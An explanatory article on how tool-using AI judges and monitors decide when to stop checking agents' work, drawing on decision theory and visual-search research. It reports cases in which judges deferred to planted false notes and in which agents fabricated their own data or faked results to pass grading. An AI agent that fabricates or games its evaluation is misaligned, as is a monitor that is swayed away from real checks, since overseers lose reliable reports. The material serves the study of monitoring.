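# Why some AI monitors investigate and others settle for surface judgments

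## What does an AI judge with tools do, and when has it checked too little?

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates another AI system's work. Much of that work now comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, clicking through programs and sending messages. Agents produce far more work than people can review by hand. Some judges score whether the agent did its task. Others, which researchers call monitors, look for harm or rule-breaking. A judge may have only a record of the run, or it may also have tools to open files, query databases or rerun code before it decides.

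Checking with tools can change a judge's verdict. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group of colleagues, and the agent sends the right deck to the right group. The transcript, or record of the agent's instructions, words and actions (many papers call it a "trajectory"), looks like routine internal mail, so a judge that only reads it reports no harm. But one member of the group has an outside address, which the transcript doesn't show. The membership list is part of the environment state, meaning the files, settings, databases and pages as the agent left them. A judge that queries the list finds the address and reports harm. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) made up this example in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* to illustrate an experiment with judges that see the transcript, the environment or both.

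### Judges that read and judges that check

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the reading judge as a single step:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the thing under judgment, such as an answer or a transcript, $C$ is the material that comes with it, such as a scoring guide, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The group's membership list is in neither $x$ nor $C$, so the judge $J$ can't get it by reasoning longer. This seldom matters for a summary or a chat reply, because $x$ and $C$ contain nearly everything that bears on quality. But it does matter for agents, because their work consists mostly of changes to a computer's state.

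An AI judge with tools can gather evidence beyond what it was given. Each action that obtains such evidence is a check. The judge's verification effort is how much checking it does before its verdict, measured in calls, tokens, time or money.

The judge that Setia and colleagues built, for example, has read-only tools for examining recorded desktop sessions. It can list the steps of a session, read the text on the screen before any step, compare two screens, view a screenshot and open the files that were on the machine before the agent began. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and limits its steps, blocks every request for evidence until the judge has listed the violations it means to look for. The judge then picks its own checks, records whether each one confirmed the suspicion, ruled it out or was inconclusive, and submits its verdict in a final call. Its instructions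 limit the number of calls and advise it to "go and look" where the agent's own account is thin.

### The checking loop

You and colleagues describe the checking judge as a loop. The state $s_t$ is everything the judge has to go on after $t$ checks. At the start, $s_0$ holds only the work under judgment and whatever context came with it. The policy $\pi$, the judge's way of choosing what to do next, picks an action $a_t$, for instance a database query:

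$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The environment, or whatever else the judge consults, returns a result $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, where $\Omega$ stands for that step. The update $u$ then folds the result into the judge's state:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The loop runs again from the new state. When the checking ends, at time $T$, the rule $g$ turns the final state into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

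In the email case, $s_0$ is the user's request and the transcript, $a_0$ is the membership query, and $o_0$ is the list that includes the outside address. One turn of the loop is enough, so $T = 1$. If the judge had decided at $T = 0$, the last formula would have reduced to $\hat{y} = g(s_0)$, the same as for the reading judge. The survey's definition of an agentic judge requires at least one real check, so a judge with tools meets it only in cases where it uses them. A verdict is a surface judgment when decisive evidence was available but the judge decided from the supplied material alone.

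The formulas don't specify whether the designer or the judge sets $T$. The designer can fix it, as in EvalPlanner, a system in the survey that writes an evaluation plan, follows it to the end and then gives its verdict. The judge can also choose $T$ as the evidence comes in. Evaluation Agent does this when it inspects visual output one aspect at a time and stops once it has enough evidence. Whatever ends the search is the stopping rule, and many working systems combine the two kinds by letting the judge stop when it chooses, up to a maximum budget.

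*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The judge lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The other model, the Probe, operates the screen to settle the unresolved ones. The judge stops as soon as it can answer "success" or "failure", and must stop after two rounds of probing even if it can't. How often such limits end the checking varies. When Setia and colleagues ran their judge on 75 desktop sessions, using GPT-4.1 and without access to the agent's account, it ended 65 of the cases itself and reached the step limit in the other ten.

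### Four causes of a wrong verdict

Sometimes no available check would have revealed the decisive fact. In one of Setia and colleagues' test cases, an attack deleted documents. The judge could inspect the machine, but without the transcript or a record of the machine's state before the attack, it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another case, a keylogging task, the harmful effect had not yet happened when the judge looked. Inaccessible evidence causes misses like these, where a judge passes faulty work, and also false alarms, where it flags sound work. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge sees only a customer-support agent's final answer, not the steps behind it. Its false-alarm rate is 0.330, even though its prompt includes a plain statement that unseen steps are not evidence of failure. These judges need wider access, or permission to abstain when the evidence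 does not settle the verdict, because more effort would not help them.

In other cases the judge could check a fact with its tools but doesn't. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs of a judge on the same piece of work. An agent had been asked to analyse an organisation's database of some 300,000 employees, but it made up its own tables, with twelve rows, and analysed those instead. The only initial difference between the runs was that, before one of them, the researchers added a false note that an expert had already found the work complete. In both runs the judge listed the tables, including the real ones, and confirmed that the agent's output was well formed. Without the note, it went on to count the rows of the real tables, found 300,024 employees and 240,124 current salaries, and after 30 calls gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With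 the note, it remarked that the agent seemed to have created the data itself, but treated this as a minor concern, stopped after 11 calls and gave 95. It stated the same confidence, 0.90, both times.

In the shorter run, the judge came very near the truth. It counted current salaries, but in the "salaries" table the agent had made rather than the original "salary" table. A judge can also spend a long time looking in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues describe a judge that had to check whether an agent had switched off Presenter Console, a feature of presentation software. When the judge's request named only the condition to check, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting. When the request also named the menu (Tools, then Options), the Probe took two. A judge that finds nothing may then treat its failed search as proof that the agent failed. The prompt for a judge in *SCOUT*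 (2026), a work on the safety of computer-use agents, contains a rule against failing a run merely because "you looked in the wrong place".

A judge can also find the right facts and still reach the wrong verdict. In another of Brown and colleagues' cases, the judge queried a database, found all 200 migrated customer records in place, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. The researchers had again planted a note, this time claiming that an expert had verified failure, and the judge failed the run, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." In a third case, the judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, but it kept probing and failed the work because of what it found in a directory unrelated to the task.

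A wrong verdict alone doesn't show why the judge got it wrong. In one episode of Setia and colleagues' experiment, a judge with tools and no transcript found the harm, but the same judge reported none when it was also given the transcript. It could get the evidence with its tools both times. Only the log of its tool calls can show whether the judge skipped the check in the second run or made it and explained the result away.

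### The worth of the next check

Under-investigation means stopping while a further check would have been worth more than it cost. In the notation of the loop, the judge stopped too early if at time $T$ there was some available check $a$ for which

$$V(a \mid s_T) > c(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the check and $V(a \mid s_T)$ is its value of information: how much better the decision would be, on average, if the judge learned the result first. Decision theory has a way to calculate $V$, but the idea is usable without numbers. A check has no value for the verdict, however cheap it is, if every possible result would leave the verdict as it stands. The missing row count in the employee database was the opposite. It needed one short query, on a table that the judge had already seen listed, to settle a doubt that the judge itself had written down.

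Judges whose evidence was out of reach did not under-investigate, because they had no useful check to make. Judges that misread what they found did not either, because they had already made the check. A judge that never looked did under-investigate if looking was worth the effort. A judge that looked in the wrong place under-investigated if it gave up while a better-aimed check was still available and worth making, as in the count of the wrong salary table. The hunt for Presenter Console is harder to classify, because the Probe took more than four times the steps that the job needed and lacked only the name of a menu.

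The number of calls alone is weak evidence of whether a judge has checked enough. Suppose a task requires speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes proves failure, and the judge that Wang and colleagues trained looks for such a slide and stops when it finds one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in the same role, asks for a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe keeps scrolling without reaching a verdict. If the notes had been complete, a judge would have had to check every slide to confirm success. The right length of an investigation therefore depends partly on what it finds, and a designer who fixes $T$ in advance has to guess that length.

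A judge can also be right to make no checks. In Setia and colleagues' experiment, ten of the harms were found only through the transcript. In eight of those, the harm was that the agent had complied with an instruction, and the machine was unchanged, so inspecting it further would have added nothing.

The test applies to what the judge knew when it stopped, not to whether its verdict turned out right. A judge that stops sensibly may still be wrong because something unlikely was true, and sound work can make a verdict right even if the judge stopped far too soon. Brown and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a judge under-investigates when it searches less than it did on the same case without the misleading note and stops at the first sign that agrees with the note. This is easier to observe because it requires only comparing two logs, without estimating what a check was worth.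 But it compares the judge with its own ordinary run, which can also be too short.

### Where such judges work

The value of a check also depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, a careless judge produces a misleading score. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades agents on 114 long computer tasks. Its judge gathers new evidence over several turns, using file, image and shell tools, and gives zero to runs with faked screenshots or hard-coded results. GPT-5.5 passes 53.5% of the tasks under outcome-only grading and 33.3% under this judge. The judge also reads the agent's action log, so the evidence it gathers with tools may not account for the whole gap.

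In training, the judge's verdict becomes the agent's reward. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the agent receives 1 if the judge finds success and 0 otherwise, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. The judge has to run on every attempt, so the compute used for each check adds up. Training on a judge's verdicts may also reinforce its systematic mistakes, as You and colleagues warn.

Developers also use judges to watch agents at work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers that start with probes of a model's internal activations, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Setia and colleagues would run their judge once over a set of test tasks and turn the routes to harm it finds into fixed checks, which are cheap to repeat. They do not propose the judge for continuous monitoring,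 because it is expensive and its results vary between runs.

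## How much checking is worth its cost?

The value of a check depends on the decision the judge would make now and the one it would make after seeing the result. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), developed ways to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) treated the value of information more generally. To calculate a check's value, the judge needs a belief about the facts and a loss for each way of being wrong.

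### The value of a result before it arrives

Let $b$ be the judge's current belief, for instance that a run contains harm with probability 2%. Let $L(d,\omega)$ be the loss from giving verdict $d$ when the truth is $\omega$. A judge that decides now picks the verdict with the lowest expected loss:

$$R(b)=\min_d\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim b}[L(d,\omega)]$$

A check $a$ returns a result $o$, which moves the belief to $b_o$. The judge doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages over the possible ones. The value of information is the expected drop in the loss:

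$$V(a\mid b)=R(b)-\mathbb{E}_o[R(b_o)]$$

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of an imaginary check that reveals the truth with certainty. If correct verdicts carry no loss, such a check would bring the expected loss to zero, so the EVPI equals $R(b)$, the expected loss of deciding now. No real check or series of checks can be worth more than this. Once the EVPI falls below the cost of every available check, the judge can stop without calculating anything else.

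The same formula gives a value of zero to any check that cannot change the verdict. If a judge will pass a run whatever it finds, a worrying result raises the expected loss from passing and a reassuring one lowers it, but these changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can stop a program from checking at all. If the program scores each check by how much it should lower the risk of one fixed action, minus the check's cost, the expected reduction is always zero, so every score is negative and the program never checks anything.

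They write about agents that act on facts stored in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent has a customer's shipping address that is sixty days old, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the parcel holds routine printed documents, the risk is too small to justify confirming the address. If it holds something valuable, the agent should confirm first. The address is equally reliable in both cases, and only the loss from a mistake differs.

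### A worked example

Suppose 2% of the runs a monitor reviews contain harm. We assign a loss of 100 to a miss, 5 to a false alarm and 0.2 to each check, all in the same units. A check signals harm in 80% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones. We also assume that each further check covers something different, so its errors are independent of those of earlier checks.

Without a check, passing a run has an expected loss of $0.02\times100=2$, and flagging it has an expected loss of $0.98\times5=4.9$. The monitor should therefore pass the run, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 2. Without a check, it should flag the run only if the probability of harm is above $5/105$, or about 4.8%.

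Out of 10,000 runs, 200 are harmful, and the first check signals harm in 160 of them. It also signals harm in 196 of the 9,800 harmless runs. A run with a signal is therefore harmful with probability $160/356$, or 45%, and the monitor should flag it. A run without one is harmful with probability $40/9{,}644$, or 0.4%, and the monitor should pass it. The total loss from errors is then $40\times100+196\times5=4{,}980$, compared with 20,000 for passing everything. The expected loss per run falls from 2 to 0.498, so the first check is worth about 1.50, more than seven times its cost.

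A second check on the 9,644 runs that passed the first signals harm in 32 of the 40 remaining harmful runs and in about 192 harmless ones. A run with this signal has a 14% chance of being harmful, which is still high enough to justify a flag. The second check avoids 3,200 in losses from missed harm and adds 960 in losses from false alarms. The net gain is 2,240, or about 0.23 per run, slightly more than the cost of the check.

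After two clean results, about 9,420 runs remain, eight of them harmful. If a third check indicated harm, the probability that the run is harmful would rise to only 3.3%, below the 4.8% that justifies a flag. The monitor would pass the run either way, so a third check alone is worth nothing. A longer series of checks wouldn't help either, because the expected value of perfect information has fallen to 0.085, less than the cost of one check.

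The table gives the average cost per run for a monitor that flags at the first signal and otherwise stops after a set number of checks. In the last row, the monitor ignores a signal from the third check, for the reason just given.

| Most checks | Cost of wrong verdicts | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.200 | 0.698 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 0.393 | 0.667 |
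| 3 | 0.274 | 0.581 | 0.855 |

Most of the gain comes from the first check. Allowing one check instead of two would lose very little, but allowing none would triple the cost.

### The same judge with the wrong costs

Suppose the monitor acts as though a miss costs 20 instead of 100, with everything else unchanged. It now flags only when the probability of harm is above 20%. The first check is worth 0.22, barely more than its cost, so the monitor makes it. If the result is clean, a signal of harm from a second check would raise the probability to only 14%, which is no longer enough to justify a flag. The second check is therefore worth nothing, and the monitor stops. It would make a second check only if the first had signalled harm, because a clean second result could then reverse the decision to flag.

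If the assumed cost of a miss is 10, the EVPI at the start is 0.2, which equals the cost of a check. Even an infallible check would only break even, and the real one is worth 0.06, so the monitor passes every run unchecked. If a miss really costs 100, this policy costs 2 per run when 0.667 was possible. A surface judgment can therefore result from correct reasoning about the wrong costs, and a reader couldn't tell it from carelessness by looking at a log of tool calls. Training rewards can also lead a monitor to act as if the wrong cost were correct, even if nobody wrote that figure down.

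Very high stakes can also make checking pointless. Suppose that only one check is available and the harm from a miss varies. If the harm is below about 19, the monitor should pass without checking. Between 19 and about 1,150, it should check and follow the result. Above 1,150, it should flag without checking, because the check is too unreliable for a clean result to justify a pass. The check is most useful when the harm is 245, where passing and flagging unchecked would be equally bad. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove a general version for their agents, showing that as the harm from a mistake grows, the best first move can go from acting, to verifying, to declining without verification. More checks, or more reliable ones, would widen the range in which the monitor should check.

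### Two boundaries

The monitor in the example stops at different times depending on what it finds. Abraham Wald developed the classic theory of such searches during the Second World War. In his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), when to stop depends on the evidence gathered so far, whereas a conventional test fixes the number of observations in advance. A companion article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes gathering cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose between two actions. The investigator sets the acceptable risk of each error.

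Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total. For each result, the judge compares how likely that result is if the run is harmful with how likely it is if the run is harmless, and adds the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(o_i\mid\text{harmful})}{P(o_i\mid\text{harmless})}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable risk of flagging a harmless run and $\beta$ the acceptable risk of passing a harmful one. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026), which uses the test to check computer systems, gives the two boundaries in their usual form:

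$$A=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad B=\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

The judge flags when the total reaches $A$, passes when it reaches $B$, and keeps checking while it is between them. With the checks from the worked example, a signal adds $\ln(0.8/0.02)=3.69$ and a clean result adds $\ln(0.2/0.98)=-1.59$. If both risks are 5%, $A$ is 2.94 and $B$ is −2.94, so one signal is enough to flag and two clean results are enough to pass. A clean result followed by a signal brings the total to 2.10, so the judge keeps checking. If both risks are 1%, the boundaries are 4.60 and −4.60, and the judge needs three clean results in a row to pass.

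Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, among all tests with the same error rates, this one needs the fewest observations on average. The boundaries are approximate because the total usually jumps past them, for example when a single signal takes it from 0 to 3.69. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) applies a rule of this type to answers from language models and proves that the overshoot never exceeds the most a single answer can move the total.

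Wald's boundaries depend on the chosen error rates, not on prevalence or the cost of a check. A judge that has those figures can instead set its boundaries to minimize expected loss. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) gives a case in which the best policy is to continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. No fixed limit on the number of observations is right in that case, because the results can keep cancelling out. However, the average number of observations under the best policy is at most the EVPI divided by the cost of one observation. For the monitor, that is $2/0.2=10$ checks, although the two-check policy in the table makes fewer than two on average. A low step limit in the harness will therefore mainly cut off cases with conflicting evidence, where a long search is most justified.

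Another problem with fixing the number of observations in advance is that the standard calculation requires the size of the effect and the variability of the results. Evaluators of language models often know neither until they have begun, according to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026).

### Which check to make first

Wald's test treats every observation alike, but a judge can usually choose among several different checks. It might run a quick query that seldom finds anything, or rerun a whole program, which takes longer but is more likely to expose a fault. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a general version of this problem. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Box $i$ costs $c_i$ to open and holds a prize $x_i$. She knows the probability of each possible prize but not which one the box holds. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize found so far.

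Weitzman gives each box a reservation price $z_i$. This is the size of prize already in hand that would make Pandora indifferent between stopping and opening that one box. Leaving out delays, it is the solution of:

$$c_i=\mathbb{E}[\max(x_i-z_i,\,0)]$$

Pandora should open the box with the highest reservation value first, and stop when her best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Each box's reservation value depends only on that box, so she never has to compare whole sequences of openings.

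The resulting order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two ways of making the same product. The alpha method would save 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega method would save 240 with probability 20% and otherwise nothing. The company should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper to research, finishes sooner and has the higher expected saving. With interest included, the best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. Omega is the better start because success would end the search at once, and the company could still research alpha if omega failed.

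The rule becomes simpler when every successful search yields the same prize $R$. If box $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, its reservation price is:

$$z_i=R-\frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

The searcher should then start with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A judge looking for one decisive fault is in nearly this position. Suppose finding the fault is worth 100, a query costs 0.2 and has a 1% chance of finding it, and a rerun costs 3 and has a 10% chance. The query's reservation price is 80 and the rerun's is 70, so the judge should start with the query, even though the rerun is ten times as likely to succeed. If finding the fault were worth only 25, the prices would be 5 and −5, and the rerun would not be worth making.

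Two of Weitzman's assumptions fit judges poorly. One is that the boxes are independent. When a judge finds nothing wrong in one place, the work is more likely to be sound, so other checks are less likely to find a fault. Weitzman warns that the best strategy can become very complicated when prizes are related. The other assumption, as the economist Laura Doval points out, is that nobody can take a box without opening it, whereas a judge can always give a verdict it has not checked.

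*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) sets out a version for AI agents that allows this. An agent has several candidate answers, one of which is right, and its favourite is right with probability $q$. Committing to the favourite is worth $q$. Verifying it first is worth

$$\gamma\,[\,q+(1-q)V_{\text{fail}}\,]$$

where $V_{\text{fail}}$ is the value of carrying on with the other candidates if the favourite turns out wrong, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, reduces the reward for each verification. With only two candidates, ruling out one settles the matter, so $V_{\text{fail}}=1$ and verification is worth $\gamma$. The agent should check if $q$ is below $\gamma$ and commit otherwise. If $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that is 95% sure should not check.

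### Looking one step ahead

A judge also spends effort reasoning and choosing where to look. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) proposed that a program should treat each step of its search as a decision, like an action in the world. This approach became known as rational metareasoning. They studied game-playing programs, which can examine possible moves almost endlessly but must eventually make one.

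*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the eventual decision from performing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Stopping has value zero, so the program stops when no computation has a positive value. For a judge, the computations include its checks.

Calculating exactly how much checking is worthwhile is usually impractical, because it means planning for every possible sequence of results. Russell and Wefald instead valued each step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program still soundly beat one that used the standard alpha-beta method and the same evaluation function. It also examined significantly fewer positions.

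The shortcut misses checks that are useful only in combination. After the first check in the worked example signals harm, the probability of harm is 45% and the monitor is ready to flag. One clean result would lower the probability to 14%, still well above the 4.8% threshold, so a single further check can't change the decision and is worth 0. But two clean results would lower it to 3.3% and overturn the flag. Planned together, two more checks are worth about 0.85. They cost about 0.33 on average, because the monitor can skip the second if the first signals harm again. A monitor that looks only one step ahead stops here and misses a net gain of about 0.52.

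Hay and colleagues find that the one-step policy tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever the one-step policy would continue, the best policy would too. A judge can therefore trust a one-step calculation that favours another check, but one that favours stopping may be wrong. The same problem arises in the previous section's unfinished investigation of the employee database, where listing the tables would rarely change a verdict by itself but lets the judge find the right table and count its rows.

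Looking two steps ahead is a partial remedy. AMV-Guard, a system built by Wang, Wang and colleagues, first looks for a single check worth making. If it finds none, it looks for a check worth making as the first of two, and it recalculates after each result. In 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, its verification cost was 33.9% lower than that of a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. An exact planner that used the same estimates but considered every sequence of checks scored the same on every reported measure. Two steps were enough in that environment, but a case needed only one or two checks on average, so an investigation that requires ten connected steps would be a harder test.

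### From theory to a stopping rule

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, turned the theory into a rule for when to stop reading ranked search results. Under the usual rules, a reader stops after finding a target share of the relevant documents. Fletcher and Stevenson ask what decision the reading is for. For example, a patent adviser must decide whether to file an application or abandon it. One earlier document that describes the invention is enough to defeat the application, so finding twenty more wouldn't change the decision.

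Their rule keeps a belief $b_d$ that such a document exists, given the $d$ documents read so far. Let $p_k^+$ be the probability that document $k$ is relevant if earlier work does exist. After $d$ irrelevant documents, the belief is:

$$b_d=\frac{b_0M_d}{b_0M_d+1-b_0},\qquad M_d=\prod_{k=1}^{d}(1-p_k^+)$$

An irrelevant document near the top of the ranking lowers the belief a lot, and one far down lowers it only slightly. The probability that the next document is decisive is $\rho_{d+1}=b_d\,p_{d+1}^+$. The reader continues as long as

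$$\rho_{d+1}\cdot\text{EVPI}(b_d)>c$$

where $c$ is the cost of reading one document. Fletcher and Stevenson tested three variants. "Greedy" applies the rule to the next document alone, "Smooth" averages the probability over the next few, and "Batch" decides on several documents at once.

On 1,000 patent cases, half of them with relevant earlier work, the rules greatly reduced the reading. When abandoning an application required strong evidence, Greedy read 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision in 89.1% of cases. A method that reads until it can certify that it has found a target share of the relevant documents was right every time, but it read 2,148. At the assumed reading cost, Greedy had the higher net utility, 0.225 against −1.898. This result depends on that cost, and a client with more at stake might well pay for the longer search.

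Evidence accumulates differently in medical reviews, where each study shifts an estimate of how well a diagnostic test works. When adopting a test required strong evidence, Batch made the right decision in 94.1% of cases and Greedy in 89.7%, though Batch read less than 1% more. This is what one would expect if single studies seldom change a decision but several together do. When weak evidence was enough, reading a fixed 100 documents gave the highest net utility, ahead of the theory-based rules.

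The rule can undervalue a decisive check, which matters for monitors. Fletcher and Stevenson justify multiplying the EVPI by $\rho_{d+1}$ by noting that one observation can't be worth more than perfect information. That is true, but it doesn't justify the multiplication, because an infallible check is worth the full EVPI however rarely it finds a fault. If the adviser would otherwise file, the EVPI already includes the probability $b_d$ that there is something to find, and $\rho_{d+1}$ includes it again. The rule then values a decisive document at only $b_d$ times its worth.

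The rule's estimate is half the correct value when the starting belief is one half, and the error is far larger when faults are rare. For the monitor with 2% prevalence, the rule gives the first check a value of $0.02\times0.8\times2=0.032$. That is less than the check's cost of 0.2, so the monitor would never start checking, even though the first check is worth 1.50. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating the value directly from the possible results, as in the worked example.

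### What a judge would have to know

All these methods require numbers that a judge seldom has. The first is a prior, the probability of a fault before any check. Fletcher and Stevenson could start from one half because they had built their patent test with that rate of faults. A monitor in use may not know whether harm occurs in one run in fifty or one in five thousand. With the costs in the worked example, a single check is worthwhile only when the prevalence is above about 0.37%, which lies between those two rates. A judge that believes faults are rarer than they are will check too little. Human searchers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) examines a related problem, in which a program samples answers from a language model without knowing how their quality varies. If that variation can take any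 form, no single stopping rule stays within a fixed distance of the best one.

A judge's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a prior estimate of how likely a fault is. Brown and colleagues' judge was just as confident when it missed the fault in the employee database as when it found it. AMV-Guard estimates the chance that a stored fact is wrong from stated confidence together with the fact's age, source and consistency with other facts, then corrects these estimates against past cases with known answers. Few judges have a comparable set of cases.

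Someone must also decide how bad each kind of error is. Fletcher and Stevenson suggest asking a practitioner how confident they would have to be before acting, which determines how bad one error is relative to the other. This suits a patent adviser who makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. But a monitor may have to apply one threshold to both a misplaced file and a leaked password, which call for very different amounts of checking.

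Less reliable checks can justify more checking, because each clean result is less reassuring. If a monitor's check catches only 40% of harmful runs instead of 80%, it should run three checks instead of two when the results keep coming back clean. A monitor that still used the 80% figure would stop after two and miss 36% of the harmful runs instead of the expected 4%. It would also overestimate how much its checks catch if it treated repeated checks as independent. A judge that counts the rows of the wrong table twice gets the same answer, so the second count adds no information.

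Finally, the theory assumes a list of possible checks, but a judge has to think of them first. In Weitzman's problem, Pandora can see all her boxes. The model that searched for Presenter Console lacked the name of a menu, and calculating costs and probabilities would not have supplied it.

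## Why do people stop searching too early?

People rarely calculate what another check is worth before they stop looking. Psychologists have learned the most about how people stop by studying visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other items, such as a T among Ls or a knife in a suitcase X-ray. Finding the target usually ends the search. If nothing turns up, the searcher has to decide when to give up, much as an AI judge has to decide when it has seen enough to pass a run.

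### A threshold that moves with experience

The best-known account of when people give up a visual search comes from Marvin Chun and Jeremy Wolfe. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) describes it. A first glance ranks the items in view by how much they resemble the target. The searcher inspects them one at a time from the top of the ranking and stops at a cut-off called the quitting threshold, leaving the unlikely ones unexamined. The threshold changes from one search to the next. After a correct "nothing there", the searcher inspects slightly fewer items the next time, and after a miss, more. Response times fit this account, because people speed up gradually over a series of correct answers and slow down sharply after a miss.

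The mechanism works only if someone tells the searcher about misses, which rarely happens outside the laboratory. A person who fails to find the scissors in a drawer concludes that they aren't there. Becker and colleagues therefore ran a test without feedback. Their 38 participants searched 24 faint rings for one with a gap at the top. The researchers used an eye tracker to make the target appear during an eye movement, so that participants wouldn't notice the change. It appeared after two seconds in one block of trials and after four seconds in another. When targets appeared sooner, participants gave up about 0.65 seconds sooner on displays that had no target. Changing the spread of the target times while keeping the average the same had no effect.

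People without feedback seem to decide how long to search partly by how long their successful searches usually take. But they can learn only from the targets they find. Someone who finds the easy targets and misses the hard ones would learn to search only as long as the easy ones take.

### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping, see-through objects that resembled the contents of X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. Such experiments are laborious because, at the 1% rate, even 2,000 images include only 20 targets.

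Experts show the same prevalence effect. Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) describes a study with 100 mammography cases, half of which had cancer. Radiologists read the cases both as a set and scattered through many months of a hospital's normal work, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. In normal work they missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double their miss rate on the set. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

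One type of target can also be rare even when targets in general are common. In a mobile game about airport security, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They found those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

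### Looking less, or needing more evidence

Quitting early is only part of the explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that how often targets appear changes both how long people look before answering "absent" and how much evidence they need before calling an item a target. Someone with a stricter criterion may look straight at a knife and decide it is something else. Searching longer would not by itself correct this error, which resembles that of the judges in the first section that had the right facts and still gave the wrong verdict.

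*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished.

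Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies in which people learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people may learn to expect nothing. Screeners and radiologists seldom get feedback so quickly, so laboratory studies that provide it may overstate the effect in real workplaces.

Some of the shift is reasonable. In the previous section's worked example, 2% of runs were harmful, and the monitor was right to pass a run after two clean checks. If half the runs were harmful and nothing else changed, it should wait for four clean checks in a row before passing one. The monitor would therefore miss a larger share of harmful runs when harm is rare, even though it calculated correctly in both cases. A higher miss rate at low prevalence is a mistake only if the misses do more harm than the longer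 search and extra false alarms needed to avoid them, as they may well do in cancer screening and airport security.

Researchers still disagree about what else contributes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that people sometimes habitually press the "absent" button and answer too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people who searched at 10% or 50% prevalence. Both explanations are harder to apply to an AI judge than a quitting threshold, because a judge presses no buttons and has no obvious equivalent of a wandering mind.

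### Attempts to undo the prevalence effect

Telling or forcing people to search more thoroughly has mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts. Some researchers used an eye tracker to show people, as they searched, which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet, but this didn't make their searches more thorough. Making people wait before they could answer didn't remove the low-prevalence effect, and experiments with two searchers gave mixed results.

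Changing the question worked better. When researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present, the prevalence effect disappeared. However, people answering this question pick a suspect in every display, including the great majority with no target. When another team added a second step, in which people said whether their suspect really was a target, the effect came back.

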